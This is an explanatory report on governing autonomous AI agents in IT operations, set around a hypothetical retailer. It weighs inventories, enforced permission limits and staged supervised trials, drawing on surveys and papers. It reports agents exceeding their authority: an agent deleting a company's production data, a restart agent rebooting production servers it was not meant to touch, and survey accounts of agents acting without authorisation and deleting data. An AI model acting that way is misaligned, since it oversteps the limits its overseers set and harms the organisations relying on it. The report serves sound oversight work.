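The retailer can change the action so that it doesn't need to estimate the rate. The agent could switch a machine off and keep its disk for a holding period instead of deleting the machine. If anyone complains, an engineer switches it back on. The worst likely result is then an interruption rather than the permanent loss of the orders.

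A job that runs once a quarter could easily miss a 30-day holding period, so 100 days would be safer. At 20 machines a month, the retailer would be storing about 67 disks at a time. If each disk costs $5 a month, that comes to about $333 a month, compared with $80 for reviewing every deletion, but the holding period also protects the retailer from mistakes that reviewers miss. A machine needed only for the annual accounts would still require a longer period or a separate backup.

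The final deletion can't be undone, so a person should approve it. By then, the reviewer will know that nobody has missed the machine for 100 days, which is better evidence than the agent had when it first called the machine idle. Zeltser's sample row for unused firewall rules works the same way, in that the AI may turn off a rule by itself but an engineer approves its permanent removal.

A holding period doesn't guarantee full recovery. According to Waghmare and Sufi, something can be restored exactly only if a complete record of its earlier state exists, whoever restores it can already do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their tests, restoring a saved file erased work that someone else had added since. The same could happen at the retailer if staff built a replacement for a machine that the agent had switched off and took orders on it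 for a week. Copying the old disk over the replacement would delete that week's orders.

A holding period can't take back information that someone has already read. If the retailer removed a temporary worker from the salary group after she had read the files, she would still know what her colleagues earn. The retailer could instead delay her access for a day and tell the files' owner in the meantime, which would at least give the owner a chance to stop the mistake before it did harm.

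Opinions differ on whether a safeguard should change an action's class. Zeltser keeps a deletion in the Delete class even when a holding period is in place, and records the holding period separately, because the action is still a deletion if the holding period fails. Waghmare and Sufi let an action move to a more reversible class if the software confirms before each action that it has saved a copy, and return it to its original class if saving fails. Their approach lets more actions run without supervision but depends on that confirmation being reliable. Zeltser's is safer for an organisation that rarely tests its backups.

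### What the software must establish before it acts

A row in the matrix records who must approve an action, but a supervised or conditional level also needs rules about evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on AI in network and IT operations and proposes an "operational assurance contract" for each of four levels. A contract specifies the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it can't bypass, how staff introduce and reverse its changes, and limits on time, cost and risk.

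| Level | What the agent may do | What evidence it must provide | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise and suggest queries | Sources for its statements, with their age where available | No ability to propose or make changes through its tools |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries | A record of its queries, the competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Rules for stopping and passing the case to a person |
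| Planner-executor | Also propose changes and carry out approved, safe types | The exact change, the conditions it depends on, an estimate of risk and a way to reverse it | Independent checks and a gradual rollout |
| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, the condition that triggered the action and evidence of recovery | Automatic reversal and regular audits |

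At the planner-executor level, the retailer's restart agent might have to show that three health checks had failed and that no payment run was in progress. A separate program would verify both conditions before passing on the restart command, since an agent that has misread the situation could also misjudge its own evidence. The agent would restart one server at a time and stop after three in an hour.

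The contract and the matrix complement each other. The matrix provides an accountable person and an expiry date, which the contract's five terms don't include. It doesn't specify what an agent must show before each action, which is the contract's main purpose. The retailer could use the matrix to set a level for each action type and attach a short contract to any action that runs without approval.

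Bilal and colleagues also suggest scoring each proposed network change:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

The organisation chooses the weights α, β and γ, and a person must approve the change if its score exceeds a set limit. Test coverage here means how thoroughly existing tests exercise the parts the change affects. Unlike an average failure rate, the score can distinguish a familiar change to two devices from an unusual one to 200. But poorly chosen weights could give a dangerous change a low score and let it through without approval.

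The evidence for the upper levels is thin. Of the 13 operational systems in the survey, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent checks, and none of the five planner-executors was tested through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as their own proposal, not as established practice. The survey covers systems built on language models, so it doesn't cast doubt on the simple autoscalers that have run in closed loops for years.

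### When past practice was wrong

Sorting actions by their record can turn old mistakes into policy. The retailer's forgotten script unlocked 1,200 accounts in 90 days, and a manager who sees it marked "independent" in the matrix may wrongly assume that someone chose that level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines a system's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept, and the script's record doesn't show that anyone accepted accountability for the unlocks.

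A low failure rate doesn't show that an action should be automated, because the engineer judged the script only by whether it did what it was meant to do. Suppose the retailer locks an account after five wrong passwords to slow down guessing. A script that reopens the account every half hour allows up to 240 guesses a day. A security manager might accept this for ordinary staff with strong passwords and refuse it for administrators. Both choices are reasonable, but the number of past unlocks doesn't help the manager choose between them.

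The record may also leave out the people an automation harms. If the recruitment service wrongly deletes an applicant's file, she may never learn why nobody called her, and the retailer will count the deletion as a success.

Managers can avoid keeping automated actions just because they already run by recording who authorised each action type and when, and leaving the entry blank if nobody did. They could then ask a colleague from another department to judge each unauthorised action type as a new proposal, showing her its failure figures but not telling her that it already runs. If she would reject it, the managers need a reason other than habit to keep it.

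Expiry dates help less than they seem to. If the script's row expired, someone would have to approve about 13 unlocks a day, and the easiest way to stop the requests would be to renew the row without reviewing it. Zeltser recommends counting renewals made without evidence, which would at least show how often this happens.

The retailer shouldn't switch off everything that lacks authorisation, because those 13 employees a day would have to phone the service desk instead. It could let the script run for another month while the security manager decides. In the meantime, an engineer could remove the script's right to reset passwords and stop it from unlocking administrators' accounts.

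## The case for setting limits first

The retailer could restrict its account-unlocking script only because an engineer had found it. If the company's directory had never let software unlock administrators' accounts, the script could not have done so even in the years when nobody knew it existed. People who favour setting limits first argue from cases like this, because an enforced limit applies to a program whether or not anyone has recorded it. They doubt that any organisation will finish its list of automated systems, especially now that employees can build agents faster than anyone can list them.

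### How a limit works on unlisted software

An administrator can attach a limit to an account or to what the account acts on. For example, she could allow the restart agent's account to restart only the 60 test servers. That limit wouldn't affect another program that uses a different account, so she has to know about each program before she can restrict it this way.

She could instead set the production servers to accept restart commands only from the infrastructure team's logins. This would have blocked the agent's nine production restarts in March, and it would block any other program that tried to restart those servers under its own account, including one installed yesterday. It would still allow a script like the 03:15 restart job, which runs under an engineer's login.

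The case for setting limits first is therefore stronger when the rules are attached to servers, databases and backups. Such rules require a list of what the organisation wants to protect, but that list changes more slowly than the software does, and someone deliberately bought or built most of the items on it. The retailer knows it has 400 servers but can only estimate how many scripts it has.

A limit can also cap a harm whose probability nobody has measured well. The retailer's 60 deletions without an error were still consistent with a failure rate as high as 4.9%. If the agent is limited to deleting two machines a day and an engineer checks the deletions every morning, it can wrongly delete at most two machines between checks, whether its failure rate is 0.1% or 10%. The cap still holds when the supplier replaces the agent's AI model.

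Shayan Mohanty, chief data and AI officer at Thoughtworks, applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that deleted the production data of the company PocketOS. He calls the incident "a missing enforcement story". On his account, the model produced an output, the output became a command, and excessive permissions let the command succeed. The remedy would be to check each action before it runs and restrict what the agent can reach. Instructing the agent to avoid dangerous actions would not be enough.

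Mohanty also argues that organisations can't add these controls later. One pilot is easy to manage, but if it succeeds, other teams want agents too, and the organisation soon has dozens with different permissions and connections. If he is right, every month spent on an inventory makes limits harder to introduce. Thoughtworks sells this kind of engineering work, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company, because restricting one agent is easier than restricting fifty that other departments already rely on.

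The same Thoughtworks article raises the questions of who owns each agent, what data it can reach and whether it has its own identity. The answers belong in an inventory. An organisation could collect them by refusing to run any new agent until someone has registered it, so the limit would help to produce the inventory.

### How far behind the lists are

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions. The executives expected their organisations to run an average of 1,661 AI agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey. That implies about 460 more agents per organisation in roughly a year, or nearly two every working day. An engineer who needed half a day to trace each new agent and find its owner would have almost no time left for the existing ones. Seventy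 per cent of the executives said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it.

Most organisations may have far fewer agents to list. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports a median of seven agents among Nudge Security customers with at least one, based on data the company collected from their systems. The two figures are hard to compare because Nudge Security counted what its product could detect, and an average gives more weight to the largest companies. Still, an organisation with seven agents can't claim that they are arriving too fast to count.

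Even seven agents may be hard to find. More than half of those customers had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own console. Many agents used the access of the employee who built them, so the logs showed the employee's name and the company's identity system had no new account to record.

Advocates of limits often cite three other sources on how incomplete the lists are: a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), IBM's guide to "agent sprawl" (its term for agents multiplying without coordination), and *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) from Salt Security's research team, Salt Labs. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives the size of the Salt survey.

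| Source | Respondents | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security, which sells agent security and helped write the questions | Had they discovered previously unknown agents in the past year? | 82% had, half of them more than once |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The same 418 | The same | How confident were they in their visibility into agents? | 68% reported high confidence |
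| IBM | The guide doesn't give a sample | IBM, which sells AI governance software | The guide doesn't give the question | 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents |
| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Salt Security, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they use | Could they consistently trace an agent's full path, from instruction to outcome, across all agents? | 12.5% could |
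| Salt Security | The same group | The same | In the past 12 months, had an agent done something the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize"? | 49.8% had confirmed or suspected it |

The Cloud Security Alliance reported in a headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, but its survey asked whether they had discovered any. An agent is no longer unknown once an organisation discovers it, and the organisations that search hardest are likely to find the most. The 18% that found none may have complete lists of their agents or may never have looked.

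At least half of the respondents must have reported both high confidence and a discovery, since 82% and 68% add up to 150%. The Cloud Security Alliance considers this a contradiction. It could be one, but a team that has just used a new search tool to find three agents may have good reason to feel more confident than it did last year.

Salt's 49.8% covers a very wide range of events. An agent that chooses its own steps will often do something nobody explicitly authorised, such as reading an extra log file, without necessarily causing harm. More worryingly, 41.9% of the respondents counted in the 49.8% said an agent had modified or deleted data, which is about 21% of all respondents if everyone answered the first question.

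These surveys are reasonable evidence that many security teams doubt their own records. They can't show whether unlisted agents cause more harm than listed ones, or how many agents a typical list is missing, because respondents can't count agents they haven't found. The margin of error on the 82% figure would be less than four percentage points if the 418 responses were a random sample. Who chose to answer matters more, as does the fact that a company selling agent discovery helped write the questions.

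The surveys also give little reason to think that organisations find limits easier to complete than lists. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do, but only 11% said their systems automatically block actions outside an agent's scope. Only 17.5% of Salt's respondents could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access for their work. Cequence also sells agent security, so it benefits from publicising that gap.

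IBM (2026) provides the closest thing to a direct comparison, reporting 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls directly into their AI systems. These organisations also deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and had 18% higher operating margins. The controls may have prevented incidents, but the comparison doesn't rule out that well-run, wealthy companies have better controls and fewer incidents for separate reasons.

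### Access that people hold and never use

Under the security principle of least privilege, each account has only the access its task requires. In March 2026, Cyera, which sells data security, and Oso, which sells software for controlling agents' permissions, published a study of how far businesses are from that standard. They analysed 90 days of activity by 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions in business applications.

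Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4% of workers did anything in most applications during a 90-day period. Those who did used 17% of the permissions they held there. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) describes the result differently, as workers using less than 4% of their access.

The two descriptions don't match. If everyone held the same number of permissions and 4% of people used 17% of theirs, people used about 0.7% of all permissions (0.04 × 0.17), leaving more than 99% unused. The 96% in Cyera's title seems to be the share of workers who never opened a typical application, not the share of permissions that nobody used.

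The 17% is probably the more relevant figure for agents. A sales manager who builds an agent in her customer database almost certainly uses that database herself, so the agent would inherit an active user's permissions, about 83% of which typically go unused.

Oso counts a permission as one kind of action on one kind of record. In its hypothetical example, a sales operations manager can view, edit, delete, export and share sales opportunities, change territories, and create or delete reports. Over 90 days, she views 15 of the 500 opportunities and edits three, so she uses two of her eight permissions. An agent working through her account could delete all 500, which she could always have done but had no reason to do.

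Agents commonly inherit access this way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% relied on shared service accounts.

In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray argues that people rarely misuse excess access because they sleep, work limited hours and don't want to lose their jobs. According to the press release, agents "will exercise every capability available to them". The study measured what workers do, so it can't support that prediction. But even one inherited right to delete customer records is enough to cause serious harm if an agent misreads a request to tidy up duplicates.

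An administrator can remove unused permissions one account at a time without a complete list of the company's software, which strengthens the case for setting limits first. Cyera says that organisations can revoke access nobody uses "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of most unused access, but someone may still need a permission that has gone unused for 90 days.

### What a strict limit breaks

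Suppose the retailer blocks every automation that isn't on its list. Its search found 180 and, by the capture-recapture estimate, missed about 20, which would all stop working. Staff might notice a missing stock report the next morning, but a job that pays suppliers at the end of each quarter could fail weeks later, when nobody remembers the change.

The people who depend on a blocked program will then look for a way around the block. Max Goss of the research firm Gartner, cited in IBM's guide, says many companies respond to agent sprawl by blocking or restricting agents. This tempts employees to use unapproved tools instead, which the company can monitor even less. Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop*, by Brendan Bonner, lists overly broad roles and temporary exceptions among the usual ways of bypassing access controls. If the retailer's administrators respond to the first failed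 payment run by restoring everyone's old rights "for now", the limit will have no practical effect.

Some limits carry much less of this risk. The retailer could bar all routine accounts from deleting backups less than 30 days old, because hardly any legitimate program needs to. It could enforce the rule today and handle the rare exception by hand. Blocking everything unlisted is far more disruptive, because the retailer would have to know every legitimate program. Advocates of setting limits first began their case by saying that no organisation can do this.

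### Running rules before enforcing them

Administrators usually avoid the disruption a new rule can cause by first running it in observe-only mode. The system lets every action through but records the ones the rule would have blocked. Administrators review the record, change the rule to allow legitimate actions, and enforce it once it would block only the actions they want to stop.

App Control for Business, a Windows feature, allows only programs that match an administrator's rules to run. According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit mode lets other programs run but logs those the rules would have blocked, and a command can turn those log entries into new rules. Suppose the retailer uses audit mode on an old server for a month and finds six unexpected programs. Five turn out to be legitimate, including one that sends stock levels to a supplier every evening. The engineer allows those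 five, investigates the sixth, and then switches to enforcement.

She has to choose how broad each new rule should be. A rule that allows one exact file will block the program after its next update, while a rule that allows everything from the same publisher may let in software she has never seen. App Control also doesn't directly control batch files, which are lists of Windows commands, although it does control the programs they start. So a forgotten batch file that uses only built-in commands could run for the whole month without leaving an entry.

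A cloud administrator can base a program's permissions on the actions already recorded in the audit log. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads up to 90 days of CloudTrail events for one role and drafts a policy containing the permissions the role used. For many services, the draft names the specific actions and leaves blanks for the resources, such as which servers the role may restart. According to AWS's documentation, the draft doesn't identify individual data events, such as reading a stored file, so an engineer has to add any that the program needs.

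Limiting an automated system to the actions in its log could quickly remove a lot of access. The retailer's restart agent has a copy of a senior engineer's rights, which might include 300 actions. If the log shows that the agent used only four, its new policy could allow only those four.

Both methods produce a kind of baseline. They record which programs or accounts perform which actions over a stated period, and the administrator uses that record to decide what to allow. Cyera, whose figures make the need for limits look urgent, tells organisations to audit what access people actually use before deploying any agent. In practice, then, setting broad limits carefully starts with measurement.

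Starting with a draft rule reduces the work. If the retailer tests a rule that the restart agent may restart only the 60 test servers, the engineer has to examine only the nine March restarts that broke it and can ignore the other 203. She also doesn't need to list every other automation in the company first. But the resulting record leaves out much of what the retailer put in its full baseline, including an owner and whether any of those 203 restarts interrupted a payment.

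### Where permissions based on past use go wrong

Like a search of the logs, an observation period can miss rare but legitimate actions, such as yearly jobs and the retailer's unused playbook for moving its website to another data centre. Permissions based on past use would leave out everything that playbook needs, and the retailer would discover this only when it tried to move the site during a power failure.

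The engineer can reduce this risk by reading the schedulers and playbooks as well as the logs, but then she is building an inventory again. She can also set up an alert to a person whenever the new rule blocks something, and keep an emergency account that can restore access quickly. These precautions work well when a block only makes a report late, but they are a poor substitute for the right permissions when the website is already down.

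Logs are a less reliable guide to the permissions an AI agent needs than to those of other automated systems. An agent's steps vary, so 90 days of logs may not contain a legitimate step it needs on day 91. An agent limited to what it has done before may fail at the unfamiliar problems that justified using it, but adding permissions for whatever it might need removes much of the protection.

Logs also contain actions that should never have happened. When the engineer fills in the blanks in the restart agent's draft policy, she may copy the server names from the March log, including the production servers that the agent was never meant to touch. The new policy would then permit the agent's past violations. It could also permit the actions of an intruder who was active during the observation period, especially one who used an ordinary employee's account. Someone therefore has to compare the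 draft with what the organisation intended, which the log doesn't record.

Even perfectly set permissions allow some harmful actions. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Oded Hareven, who says the risk lies in "authorized access that isn't controlled in real time". Akeyless, which surveyed 400 IT and security leaders, sells a product for controlling access in real time. Salt Security reports that 95.8% of the attack attempts it analysed came from authenticated sources, meaning the attacker had already logged in or presented a valid credential. These attackers may not have had permission for every action they tried, but a rule that checks only who is asking would not stop them.

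The retailer has the same problem even without an attacker. Its service-desk agent needs permission to add employees to the payroll group, and the same permission lets it add the wrong person. Removing the permission would prevent that mistake, but the agent could no longer add the right people either. An automatic check of the names would help, but an engineer would add one only if she knew that the agent confuses names. She would learn that by checking how its past changes turned out.

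## The case for extending authority by supervised trial

In a supervised trial, the retailer's service-desk agent would propose group changes for a few weeks, and a person would approve or reject each one. The retailer could then find out that the agent confuses similar names before anyone gets the wrong access. People who favour supervised trials think this record of the agent's own work matters more than a survey of the company's old automation. A search of old scripts can't find a fault that only the new agent has, and an administrator is unlikely to write a limit against a fault nobody has seen.

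*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) presents the general version of this view, in which agents move in stages from assisting people to acting within set rules, much as driverless cars have. People intervene less as an agent's behaviour proves consistent and predictable.

### How an agent's mistakes differ from a script's

A script that gives new employees their access might look up each person's job title and add them to a fixed list of groups. If someone renames a job title, the script fails for everyone who holds it, and an engineer can find the line responsible. An agent doing the same work reads a manager's message, such as "give Anna the same access as the rest of payroll", and has to work out which Anna the manager means and which groups she needs. It may handle the request correctly one day and get an identical one wrong the next.

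Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of variation in 15 AI models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low consistency. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Over two years, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly.

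The tests covered only customer service and general research tasks, and stronger models have come out since. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the agent the retailer would buy, which is a reason to test that agent on the retailer's own work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working without supervision.

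### RapDev's three stages

*How to Roadmap Autonomous Operations* (Cespedes, 2026) describes a promotion cycle proposed by the IT automation vendor RapDev. Each scenario, such as restarting a frozen web service, starts in the "assisted" stage, where the software detects the problem and proposes an action, and a person checks the proposal and carries it out. In the "supervised" stage, the software acts automatically while staff watch. After perhaps 10 to 20 successful runs in a row, the scenario becomes "autonomous", with continued auditing of its success rate. A small group meets for half an hour a week to decide on promotions and maintain the list of certified scenarios. A certified scenario that fails even once returns to the supervised stage.

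RapDev's "supervised" actions are unsupervised by this report's definition, because nobody approves each one before it takes effect. The cycle also has no minimum number of runs before the software can leave the assisted stage, so it could begin acting alone with almost no record. The retailer could avoid this by counting the 10 to 20 runs while a person still approves every restart.

Other vendors offer similar levels of authority. NeuBird's *Earned Autonomy* has four, and agents gain the right to make changes by proving their accuracy. Edge Delta has five, starting with agents that can only observe, but a customer's whole account must be at the same level. That makes it hard to give agents more authority over restarts, based on a good record there, without also giving them more authority over other actions.

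NHI Mgmt Group's *Should organisations let AI agents move from read-only to autopilot?* says there is no accepted standard for when to promote an agent. It recommends treating promotion as a grant of extra privileges, and it puts less weight on the agent's accuracy than on whether the organisation can limit, trace and reverse what the agent does.

### What ten or twenty clean runs show

The zero-failure bound was 4.9% for the retailer's 60 deletions, but it gives much weaker assurance for RapDev's thresholds. The table also shows how an agent that fails 5% of the time would do against them.

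| Clean runs required in a row | Highest failure rate they don't rule out | Chance that the 5% agent passes at the first attempt | Average number of runs before it passes, if it can keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 13 |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 36 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% | 240 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Under 0.0001% | About 96 million |

If an agent can start a new streak after each failure, even a poor agent will eventually complete a short streak and be promoted. The retailer's services need about ten restarts a day, so the 5% agent would usually be promoted within two days at the lower threshold. The 26% bound also doesn't hold after a restarted count, because one failure followed by ten clean runs gives a bound of about 36% for all eleven.

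The retailer should therefore set the trial's length in advance and count every run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly recommends deciding on the minimum acceptable results before testing begins.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the retailer can accept a 1% failure rate, it would do better to run a longer trial and allow a few failures.

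A run also counts as clean if nobody has noticed the mistake yet. The retailer makes 20 group changes in six days, but half of its wrong changes go unnoticed for more than 16 days. An agent could pass RapDev's test and start work on its own before anyone discovered its mistakes. The rule that a single failure ends certification would also take effect late, since the agent would make about 53 more changes in those 16 days. Both rules suit restarts much better, because staff notice a bad restart within minutes.

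There are intermediate steps between full supervision and full authority. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach to driverless cars called confidence bootstrapping, which keeps early use small and expands it as failure-free operation supports stronger predictions. Similarly, after 20 clean restarts, the retailer might let the agent restart two unimportant services without supervision and add others later.

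### Cases a trial can miss

Twenty clean restarts may be one case repeated 20 times. If a faulty web service runs out of memory every night, the agent can build a perfect record by restarting it, and the engineer still won't know how the agent handles a frozen database. She could list the main kinds of case beforehand and require several of each, including requests worded differently.

Rare cases are harder to cover in a trial. Suppose one restart request in 50 arrives during a payment run, when the agent should wait but always goes ahead. A trial of 20 requests has a 67% chance of including no such case. The engineer can stage a payment run on a test server to see what the agent does, but only if someone has thought of the problem.

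A new AI model makes a trial's clean runs out of date, along with a baseline's failure rate. Repeating a 300-run trial would take a month for restarts but about 15 months for deletions. Supervised trials therefore work best for frequent actions, and rare ones may still need approval.

### A staged design for Microsoft's cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes staged autonomy for incidents in the network behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One agent classifies an incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. If the check fails, the system reverses the repair.

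The agents' authority has five levels. At level 0 they suggest actions, and at level 1 they act after approval. At level 2 they act alone and a person reviews the results. At level 3 they handle approved categories of incident without human involvement, and at level 4 they can also revise their own procedures.

To move up a level, an agent must meet thresholds for its success rate, speed, unnecessary or wrong actions, reversals and human overrides, and keep meeting them for a minimum period. Malik gives no figures for the thresholds or the period. Too many failures in one category lower the agent's level for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. This is more forgiving than RapDev's rule, but a network with thousands of incidents will have some failures however good its agents are.

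The system reportedly resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. The paper gives no incident counts or controlled comparison for these results. Engineers may also have fixed the well-understood incidents faster than average before the agents were deployed.

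Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the promotion rules kept the network safe. The system also limits which devices each agent can reach, how many it can affect at once and how quickly it can act, and those limits may be much of the reason the network stayed safe. People are still needed for new kinds of failure and for incidents that involve both the network and other systems.

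The follow-up, *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), describes a system in which an agent investigates unfamiliar incidents freely but needs approval before it changes anything. A method that succeeds becomes a template. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, at least 90% of them following the same sequence of actions, the template can become a fixed series of steps in which the AI model only interprets information. After at least 50 successful runs in that form, and a person's review of the logic, it can become an ordinary script that uses no model. Over eight months, the share of the system's runs handled by such scripts rose from zero to about 45%.

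Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 5.8%. But turning a proven method into a script largely solves the problem of model changes, because the supplier can't alter the script by updating its model. It also makes the steps repeatable, whereas Malik estimates that the original agent runs were only about 50% reproducible.

The script can still break when its environment changes. After an update changed the format of a device's output, one script failed and the system automatically reverted to the version that used a model to interpret the output. Demotion in this design can therefore give an AI model more work, whereas RapDev's cycle would bring back a person to supervise.

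### How far published systems have got

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 published systems that use language models to help run online services. They classified each system by what it did when its developers evaluated it, rather than what its design might permit. Fourteen only gave advice, six chose their own queries and investigated incidents but could not change anything, and two could make changes.

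None of the 22 systems was at the level in between, where software prepares or carries out an action that a person has explicitly approved. A supervised trial would gather most of its evidence at that level, so the audit offers no direct way to check whether a good record under approval predicts a good record without it. The 22 systems don't include Malik's.

The two systems that could make changes were Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults and can undo its repairs, but its developers tested it only on simulated incidents. Zhao and colleagues grade such evidence on a five-step scale.

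| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | That the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including deliberately introduced faults | How accurate systems are relative to each other on prepared cases |
| E2 | A replay of real past incidents | How a system does on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment, user study or trial alongside live work | That people use the system, though not that outcomes improved |
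| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | How the system affects recovery and what harm it causes |

Nissist's evidence is E3 and STRATUS's is E1, so neither has controlled evidence of what happens in production. Malik's results would probably count as E3. The only E4 result in the survey is for Narya, which predates AI agents. Narya predicts failures and takes one of a few preventive actions on virtual machines. Its developers measured the results in production over 15 months, which was feasible partly because it had so few actions available.

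The survey also gives a reason to check more than the final result in a trial. On the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, systems named the correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but only 61.5% when they also had to show a verified path to the fault, and 20.7% when they had to identify every root cause. If a trial checks only the final result, an agent that restarts the right server for the wrong reason is credited with a success, even though it may fail on the next case.

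Zhao and colleagues propose an adoption path that begins with a catalogue of services, versions and owners. The organisation then picks a first action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. It replays past incidents to compare the agent with existing rules and with what people did at the time. The agent then runs in shadow mode, where it works on live incidents but can't change anything. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first project, partly because it exposes corrections that employees had been making unnoticed and data that is missing.

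After shadow mode, the agent carries out approved actions, each with conditions to check first and a way to reverse it. The organisation then lets it act unsupervised on a small part of production, and extends this only if repeated results are good. If unsupported actions increase or monitoring coverage changes, the agent returns to shadow mode. At the retailer, restarts would be a sensible first choice, while deletions are too rare. This path combines other people's work, and nobody has yet compared organisations that followed it with ones that didn't.

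### What a trial leaves out

People who favor establishing a baseline first reply that a trial needs something to compare its results with. D'Antonio and Xie studied an agent that advised eight Amazon engineers on 232 incidents over 17 weeks (*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, 2025). In the first phase, the average time to resolve an automatic alert fell from 12.9 days in week 3 to 0.7 days in week 8. In the second phase, it was under one day in week 6 and nearly nine days in week 7.

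The agent worked on every incident, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. D'Antonio and Xie also later wished they had measured how long engineers took to diagnose each problem, but the ticketing system hadn't recorded it. A brief review beforehand might have revealed that gap. In RapDev's guide, Cespedes similarly advises measuring incident volumes, repair times and costs before building anything. Neither case requires a list of every old script, though, and a trial that left some incidents to engineers alone would have provided its own comparison.

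The second, stronger objection is that a trial may not show how the agent and other automation affect each other. In shadow mode the agent changes nothing, so no other software reacts to it. When a person must approve each action, the delay can hide a conflict. If the retailer's cost-saving agent has to wait an hour for permission to remove two copies of the website, its conflict with the autoscaler looks like an occasional odd request. The two start undoing each other's changes every few minutes only after the agent no longer needs approval.

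Old automation can also make a new agent look better than it is. If the agent stops the wrong program during its trial, an older controller may restart it within seconds, and the engineer will record a success. The agent's mistakes will start to matter when someone retires the controller. To catch them during the trial, the engineer needs a baseline of what other software already does on the same servers.

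A trial of new agents also does nothing about software that already acts without supervision. The retailer's account-unlocking script never had a trial, and it would have kept unlocking administrators' accounts no matter how carefully the company tested its agents.

Finally, a trial's results are only as reliable as its reviewers. Fixify's rejection rate could have fallen because the agents improved or because the analysts grew tired, and a promotion rule that counts approvals would promote the agents in either case.

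### How much of a script's record carries over

Suppose the retailer replaces its account-unlocking script with an agent that first judges whether the person asking owns the account. Parts of the script's record would remain useful because they describe the work, such as the 1,200 unlocks in 90 days and the harm from letting an intruder in, but the 0.5% failure rate applies only to the script.

Engineers in other fields have had to decide how far an old record applies. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss products whose service history comes from a different environment. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) cautions that old data often represent a new system poorly because the design, use and surroundings have changed. It recommends asking experts how much they expect reliability to change.

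Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced...*, show how much depends on that judgement. If the old system's failure rate is known to be p and an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − (1 − p)c

With p at 0.5% and c at 90%, this is 10.45%. The assessor is 90% confident that the agent fails at most 0.5% of the time. If she is wrong, which she considers 10% likely, the script's record does not rule out an agent that fails every time.

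A short trial rules that out. By a related formula in the same paper, 20 clean unlocks would reduce the worst-case expected rate from 10.45% to about 0.7%, or to about 1.8% if the assessor's confidence was only 50%. These figures are averages over every rate she thinks possible, so they can be far below the 14% upper bound for 20 clean runs. But her confidence has to come from what she knows about the agent, such as whether a separate program checks the person's identity, and not from the script's log.

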